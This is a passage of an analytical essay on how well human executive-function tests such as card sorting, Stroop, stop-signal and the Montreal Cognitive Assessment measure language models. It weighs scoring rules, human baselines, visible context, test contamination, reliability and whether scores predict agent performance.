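The most basic objection is that categories derived from people may not fit machines. Burnell and colleagues accept that some human abilities may be irrelevant to AI and that AI systems will develop abilities their list doesn't cover, and they call the list a starting point. That defence is reasonable if the aim is only to test whether a system can do what people can do, because the comparison doesn't require machines to have the same mental structure as people.

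Burnell and colleagues also have a more ambitious hope, that the profiles will help explain why systems fail. *CogArena* found that scores on tasks with the same label did not help predict one another beyond a model's general level. If that is also true of newer systems, a low score for executive functions would show that a system did badly on the chosen tasks, but would do little to predict its results on other tasks under the same heading. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to show how the ten scores relate to performance in real work. Turn Bench's designer similarly says that the games do not closely match real use or establish that results hold up when the prompts change.

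Developers can also train their models on published tests. DeepMind proposes private items and outside audits to address this, but the contest conflicts with keeping items private, since Kang and Aaron describe open results as part of the purpose of Kaggle's hackathons. A program that generates new schedules or games would prevent a model from memorising answers, though not from practising that kind of problem. Humanity's First Exam keeps 432 of its 544 questions private.

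The hardest choice is whether to test AI systems with their built-in tools. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, tools included, because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together and because people use the system as a whole. They admit that this is a little like concluding that someone has become more intelligent after picking up a calculator.

Kang and Aaron give an example of how much the software around a model can affect its results. After Kaggle published a comparison of models, one lab reran the test with compaction switched on and got substantially better results for its own model. Compaction condenses earlier text to save space in the context window, and Kaggle had not used it for any model. In a working-memory test, compaction could change what the model has to keep track of.

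Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people the same tools as the systems they are compared with. This makes the comparison fairer, but it can also remove the need for the ability being tested. A notepad removes most of the memory demand from n-back, and code can remove the conflict from a Stroop test. Burnell and colleagues leave these decisions to be made test by test. For executive functions, the strictest comparison would probably forbid such aids to both sides, but it would then be a poorer measure of the system as people actually use it.

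## What decides the result, and what a score can show

Between May 2025 and March 2026, three research groups published card-sorting results for language models and reached three different conclusions. Hao and colleagues judged the models to be at human level, while de Langis and colleagues judged them to be well below it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), which introduced NeuroCognition, placed the leading models in the human range when given the cards as text.

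### Why card sorting gave three verdicts

The three papers use different scores, which makes their results seem to disagree more than they do. But each gives enough information to calculate the share of cards a model sorted correctly. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 8.3 errors on 64 cards when it read descriptions and reasoned in writing, so it sorted 87% correctly.

| Cards sorted correctly from text | Models answering at once | Models reasoning in writing | People |
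|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | 37–39% | 84–87% | 85% (with images) |
| de Langis and colleagues | 12–52% | 14–53% | 77% (estimate) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues, easy version | – | 79–84% for eight models, 24% and 34% for two | – |

The first two studies largely agree where their conditions overlap. When GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to answer immediately, they did about as badly as the open models that de Langis and colleagues tested. The "human-level" conclusion comes entirely from the runs with written reasoning.

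But reasoning alone is not enough. The two small reasoning models in the second study never scored above 53%. All ten models in the third study could reason, yet GLM-4.6V and Qwen3-VL-235B still failed. Qwen3-VL has 235 billion parameters, more than three times as many as any model that de Langis and colleagues tested, so size does not guarantee success either. Most likely, a model needs to reason in writing well enough to keep track of which rules the feedback has excluded.

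The "well below human" verdict holds with either human baseline, because 53% is far below both 77% and 85%. The choice of baseline matters more for the best models. When they reasoned, all three of Hao's models would have beaten the 77% estimate, but they were about equal to the people Hao and colleagues tested. The 77% estimate comes from a 1997 study in which people averaged 58.9 errors on 252 cards, a much longer test.

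The scoring rule can reverse a result. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered at once, it sorted 57% of the cards correctly from images and 39% from text. But it completed more categories with text, 0.5 compared with 0.1, because a category requires ten correct answers in a row. A model that often gets seven or eight in a row and then makes a mistake completes almost no categories.

The timing of the rule changes may also have lowered the scores in the second study. De Langis and colleagues changed the rule after 10 to 15 cards, whether or not the model had learned it. In the other two studies, the rule changed only after a run of correct answers, so a slow learner had more time. GLM-4.6V needed an average of 29 cards to complete its first rule in NeuroCognition's easy text version, so on the faster schedule the rule would have changed before the model had learned it.

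Differences in the instructions probably matter less. Hao and colleagues told the models that the rule would use a single feature, and removing part of that explanation greatly lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's performance. But de Langis and colleagues also tried prompts that named the features and explained a good strategy, and the best score without reasoning was still only 52%. Image quality is not the explanation either, since all three verdicts can be compared using text alone.

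No one appears to have run the same models through all three versions. Even a small experiment would help, such as giving GPT-4o and Qwen2 72B the first two tests, with and without reasoning, and giving the same tests to one group of people. If reasoning matters most, GPT-4o should fall to around 40% on either test when it has to answer immediately. The experiment should also include current models, because none of these conclusions is about a model released in the second half of 2026.

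### What a visible history changes

In most of the tests, the researchers kept every earlier stimulus in the context window, so the models did not need to remember it. *CogBattery* includes an example from outside executive functions, a word-learning test in which people heard the same 16 words several times. They recalled 7.2 words on the first round and gained about 1.5 with each repetition. The models recalled 13.5 on the first round and did not improve. Hou and colleagues do not treat the models' results as a learning curve, because the models could still copy from the list.

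Telling a model not to use information does not remove that information from its context window. In the points-tracking test *WMIP*, the prompt told models that they could not refer back to the starting values, although the values were still there. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the final answers whether a model kept a running total or recalculated it from the full list.

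A visible history can also change whether a model outscores people. On NeuroCognition's hard text version of box search, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.866. People scored 0.838 under the clinical rules, which require them to remember their moves, and 0.970 when they could see their moves, as Claude could. Seeing the history also raised people's average on card sorting from 0.782 to 0.838, even though the history does not include the sorting rule.

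A model's score can depend on what kind of record it has of earlier events. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) compares agents that had no such record with agents that had one of four kinds. Across 17 psychological tasks, having a record raised the share of best possible choices by an average of 7.5 percentage points, with gains on 14 tasks. The most useful kind of record varied with the task and the model, so a result obtained with one memory system may not hold for the same model with another.

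### Tests that depend on time

Many executive tasks, such as go/no-go, are hard only because people have to respond quickly. In *CogBattery*, people pressed the key on 21.4% of no-go trials, while the nine largest models, with at least 27 billion parameters, never did. Without time pressure, the task mostly tests whether a model can apply a written rule, so the models' perfect record on these trials doesn't show that they have better inhibition.

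The stop-signal task loses even more when given to AI systems. Psychologists use it to estimate how long a person needs to cancel a response already under way, treating each trial as a race between responding and stopping. Suppose someone's median response time is 500 milliseconds, and a tone that sounds at 250 milliseconds makes them stop on half the trials. The responses they fail to stop are the faster half, which finish before 500 milliseconds, so stopping must take about 500 − 250 = 250 milliseconds.

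A language model that reads "the tone sounded" in its prompt has not begun to answer, so it has no response to cancel. Its accuracy can show whether it follows the instruction to withhold an answer, but the test has no equivalent of stopping time. An experimenter could insert the signal while the model was already writing, which would be closer to the original task. Even then, the delay would be measured in tokens, and it would be unclear how to compare tokens with milliseconds.

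The probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers can partly substitute for reaction time, since they can reveal interference even when the answer is correct. The substitute is only partial because a low probability is a sign of uncertainty and does not mean that the model took longer. Answer probabilities can also be a better guide to whether an answer is correct than the confidence a model states in words. Hou and colleagues reran 51 *CogBattery* models on general-knowledge questions. In the 41 models with enough data, answer probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers with a score of 0.763, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence scored only 0.569.

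### Failures from outside the ability being tested

Every test requires skills other than the one it is meant to measure, which psychologists call auxiliary demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models*, compared easier and harder ways of testing the same ability. For grammar, the harder way is to ask a model which of two sentences is correct, and the easier way is to check which sentence it assigns a higher probability. Models scored lower with the harder methods, and the drop was greatest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A small model may therefore score lower than a large one partly because of the test format.

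Executive tasks have many such demands. A model may misread a picture, take a 2-back instruction for 1-back, or fail to answer in the required form. In *WMIP*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved none of 30 problems with the original wording and 27 of the same 30 with a more casual wording. Its answers to the original version all hit the 16-token limit. Changing the wording also changed the ranking of the 18 models. The average correlation between rankings from two wordings was only 0.67.

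A well-chosen control question can expose these problems. Hou and colleagues included *WMIP* questions about characters whose points never changed while other characters gained and lost points, so the correct answer was printed at the start of the prompt. The models still got only 38% to 52% of these questions right, mostly but not always because they ran out of tokens. When asked about a single character, the nine models that ran on the researchers' own machines gave 95 usable answers, and 86 were wrong. The character's points had not needed updating, so a failure to update cannot fully explain a low score on the main questions.

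Even the labels on the answers can affect the result. In a *CogBattery* task, models judged whether a string of letters followed a hidden grammar and then bet one or two sweets on being right. Most always made the same bet, including Gemma 3 27B, which was right 86.7% of the time but always bet one. Much of this apparent inability to judge their own accuracy was a preference for a label. When the researchers relabelled the bets A and B and swapped which letter stood for the larger bet, at least 30 of the 51 models they retested chose the same letter on 90% or more of their bets, regardless of its meaning.

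### Reasoning, tools and familiar tests

Whether written reasoning is a fair aid depends on the task. In card sorting, people are supposed to work out the rule and can think in words as they do it, so allowing a model to reason in writing makes the comparison fairer. In a memory task, written reasoning acts as a notepad, which experimenters normally don't allow people to use. Models did far better on *WMIP* when they could write out their steps, but the higher score measures something closer to arithmetic on paper. Code can change a task even more, as when GPT-5 wrote a program to name ink colours.

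Reasoning can also lower scores. Haznitrama and colleagues gave four models a multiple-choice text version of Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, and the models scored higher with reasoning turned off. The researchers suggest that long chains of thought gave the models more chances to be misled by the wrong options. A study that tests a model only with reasoning on, or only with it off, can therefore underestimate it.

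Another difficulty is that training data contains many descriptions of famous tests. Card sorting has appeared in textbooks and papers since the 1940s. A model can't memorise the answers to a freshly shuffled deck, but it may already know that the rule is colour, shape or number and that it changes after a run of successes. For a person, discovering this is a large part of the test. *CogBattery* replays trial sequences from public datasets without checking whether the models had seen them in training.

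Hao and colleagues' alien-planet version changed the words but kept the procedure. A stronger check would change the structure so that knowing the standard test was no help or even a disadvantage. For instance, the rule could depend on two features at once. It could also stay the same for the whole session, in which case a model that relied on textbook knowledge would keep checking for rule changes that didn't happen.

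### Reliable scores and valid scores

The construct validity of these tasks was a problem before anyone used them to test AI systems. Most executive tasks draw on several abilities, as Miyake and colleagues pointed out. A task can also produce a large effect in a group and still be a poor way to compare the people in it.

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2018) demonstrated this in *The Reliability Paradox*. They tested people on seven well-known tasks, including Stroop, flanker, go/no-go and stop-signal, and retested them three weeks later. The reliability of the measures ranged from 0 to 0.82, and many were too low for ranking individuals. In simplified form,

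reliability = *B* / (*B* + *E*)

where *B* is the variance of people's true scores and *E* is the variance due to measurement error. Suppose that the average Stroop effect is 160 milliseconds, that people's true effects have a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds, and that the error in each measurement has a standard deviation of 30. Almost everyone will show the effect, but the reliability is 225 / (225 + 900), or 0.20. The similarity between people that makes the effect so easy to reproduce also makes it hard to say who has more of it.

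Language models, by contrast, differ enormously from one another, so *B* is large. In *CogBattery*, the reliability of the main scores was between 0.869 and 0.999 for every task except the betting one. Yet grouping the tasks by the ability they are supposed to measure predicted scores no better than grouping them at random. High reliability means that a model would get a similar score if tested again, but that score will still be misleading if the model consistently misreads the instructions.

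A test that is valid for people has to be validated again for models, as Haznitrama and colleagues acknowledge. Psychologists require measurement invariance before they compare two populations, which means the same score must reflect the same level of ability in both. No one has established this for people and language models on an executive task. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that a model that matched people on all their tests could be said to simulate human-like abilities, but not to have the same underlying mechanism.

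Many tests that don't come from psychology have the same problem. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many aimed to measure abilities with vague or disputed definitions, and only about 16% used a statistical test to compare models. Executive-function tests have the advantage of drawing on decades of debate about definitions, but they lose it if the version converted for AI no longer requires the ability that psychologists were debating.

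### Does a score predict how an agent works?

A less theoretical way to defend a test is to show that it predicts something useful. Companies now give agents tasks that last hours or days, which seem to require goal maintenance, updating and recovery from failed plans. No published study appears to show that executive-task scores predict how agents behave on such long tasks.

*WMIP* provides the nearest evidence. Hou and colleagues used Kendall's *τ* to compare the scores of 18 models with their positions on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking of how well models use software tools. Kendall's *τ* is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The points-tracking score had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.45 with three leaderboard scores, while single-step arithmetic, which requires no tracking, had correlations of 0.69 to 0.74. With 18 models,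 the difference could be due to chance, but the result gives no reason to think that tracking predicts tool use better than single-step arithmetic does.

In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen recent models as agents on simulated banking requests. The agent has to check a customer's identity, follow the bank's policies and use the right tools. They scored seven parts of each agent's behaviour, including planning, keeping track of the situation and recovering from errors. They then tried to predict these scores from seven ordinary benchmarks, basing each prediction only on models from other providers.

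The benchmarks predicted all seven better than the average did, but the predictions were only partly accurate. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were within four points of each other on every benchmark, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 for recovery and GPT-5.5 scored 37.9. Recovery scores count only cases in which an agent had already made an error, so they may rest on few examples. Claude models tended to do better than their benchmarks predicted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse.

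None of the seven benchmarks was an executive-function task, so an obvious next experiment is to add one. If card sorting measures flexibility in these models, adding it should improve predictions of recovery more than predictions of, for example, how well a model understands the customer's goal. Ye's test with failing tools would also be a good candidate, since it is already close to what agents do. A task that improved predictions in this way would be useful even if psychologists never agreed on what it measured.

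### A dementia test for chatbots

*Age Against the Machine* (Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz, 2024), published in the light-hearted Christmas issue of *The BMJ*, went much further in interpreting chatbots' scores as if they were human patients' scores. The researchers gave leading chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test of memory, attention, language and executive functions that doctors use to screen for early dementia. A score of at least 26 out of 30 is usually considered normal. GPT-4o scored 26, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 25, and Gemini 1.0 scored 16. The researchers reported that nearly all the chatbots showed signs of mild cognitive impairment, and that older versions tended to do worse, as older patients do.

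The scores are evidence of what those chatbots could do, but they don't support the diagnosis. All of the chatbots did badly at drawing a clock and at connecting numbers and letters in order, which would have mattered to a hospital that planned to use them for visual work. But the cut-off of 26 comes from studies of people, in whom a low score can be a sign that a disease is damaging abilities they used to have. A chatbot that cannot draw a clock has usually never been able to. Similarly, the comparison between Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 shows that the later product was better, not that the earlier one had declined with age.

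The clock-drawing test also illustrates an auxiliary demand. Doctors use it because nearly every healthy adult can hold a pencil and draw a circle, so a strange clock points to a problem with planning or spatial thinking. For a system that mainly produces text, drawing may be the hardest part.

### A model of human choices

Centaur raises the opposite problem, because its results look very human. In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did. It also made good predictions after some changes to the experiments, such as a new cover story.

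Critics soon tested whether Centaur shared human limits. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues reported that it could recall as many as 256 digits, while people typically manage about seven. This is less surprising because Centaur was built from Llama 3.1 70B, which repeated lists of 50 digits almost perfectly when de Langis and colleagues tested it. Training on human choices evidently left that ability in place.

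*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more generally that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition. Centaur specifies no mechanism, and a system this flexible could probably learn any data with regular patterns, whether or not a mind produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) applies a similar argument to the two-step task, in which each first choice usually leads to one of two further sets of options. People who plan consider where each first choice is likely to lead, while others repeat whatever was last rewarded. Centaur reproduces the mix of the two styles that people show, but has no explicit mechanism for evaluating a first choice by planning ahead.

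Centaur has no explicit planning mechanism, but it may still plan, since a network may learn to do so without a component built for it. The digit result is the stronger criticism because it is a failed prediction. Centaur is still useful for predicting choices like those in its training data. As a theory of human memory, however, it would have to fail where people fail, and its span of 256 digits is far longer than a person's.

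### How quickly a failure becomes out of date

Negative results may soon stop being true of the best systems. ARC-AGI-3 is an interactive reasoning test in which the player has to discover the goals and rules of small games without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. That score is weak evidence about later models.

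Its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, shows how quickly such scores can change. Among the models they tested, Haznitrama and colleagues list published scores of 9.9% for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, released three months later. These are not executive-function tests, and a model could improve on them without improving at box search. But they require working out unfamiliar rules, and a threefold difference between models released three months apart is a good reason not to assume that card-sorting or Stroop failures from 2024 and 2025 still apply to newer models.

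Flaws in a test remain after models' scores change. If unclear instructions caused a low score, a better model may score higher just by guessing what the experimenter meant, and its score will be no easier to interpret.

### Questions to ask about a new result

- Which model did the researchers test, when was it released, and could it reason in writing or run code?
- What could the model look back at when it answered, and did the people in the comparison have the same record?
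- Did a control show that the model could see the material, had understood the rule and could answer in the required form?
- Would guessing, always giving the same answer or copying part of the prompt produce a similar score?
- Did people take the same version of the test, and does their difficulty with it come from time pressure that the model never faced?
- Does the result hold with new wording, new items and a structure that the model could not have read about?
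- Does the score predict anything outside the test, and does it do so better than a plain measure of general ability?
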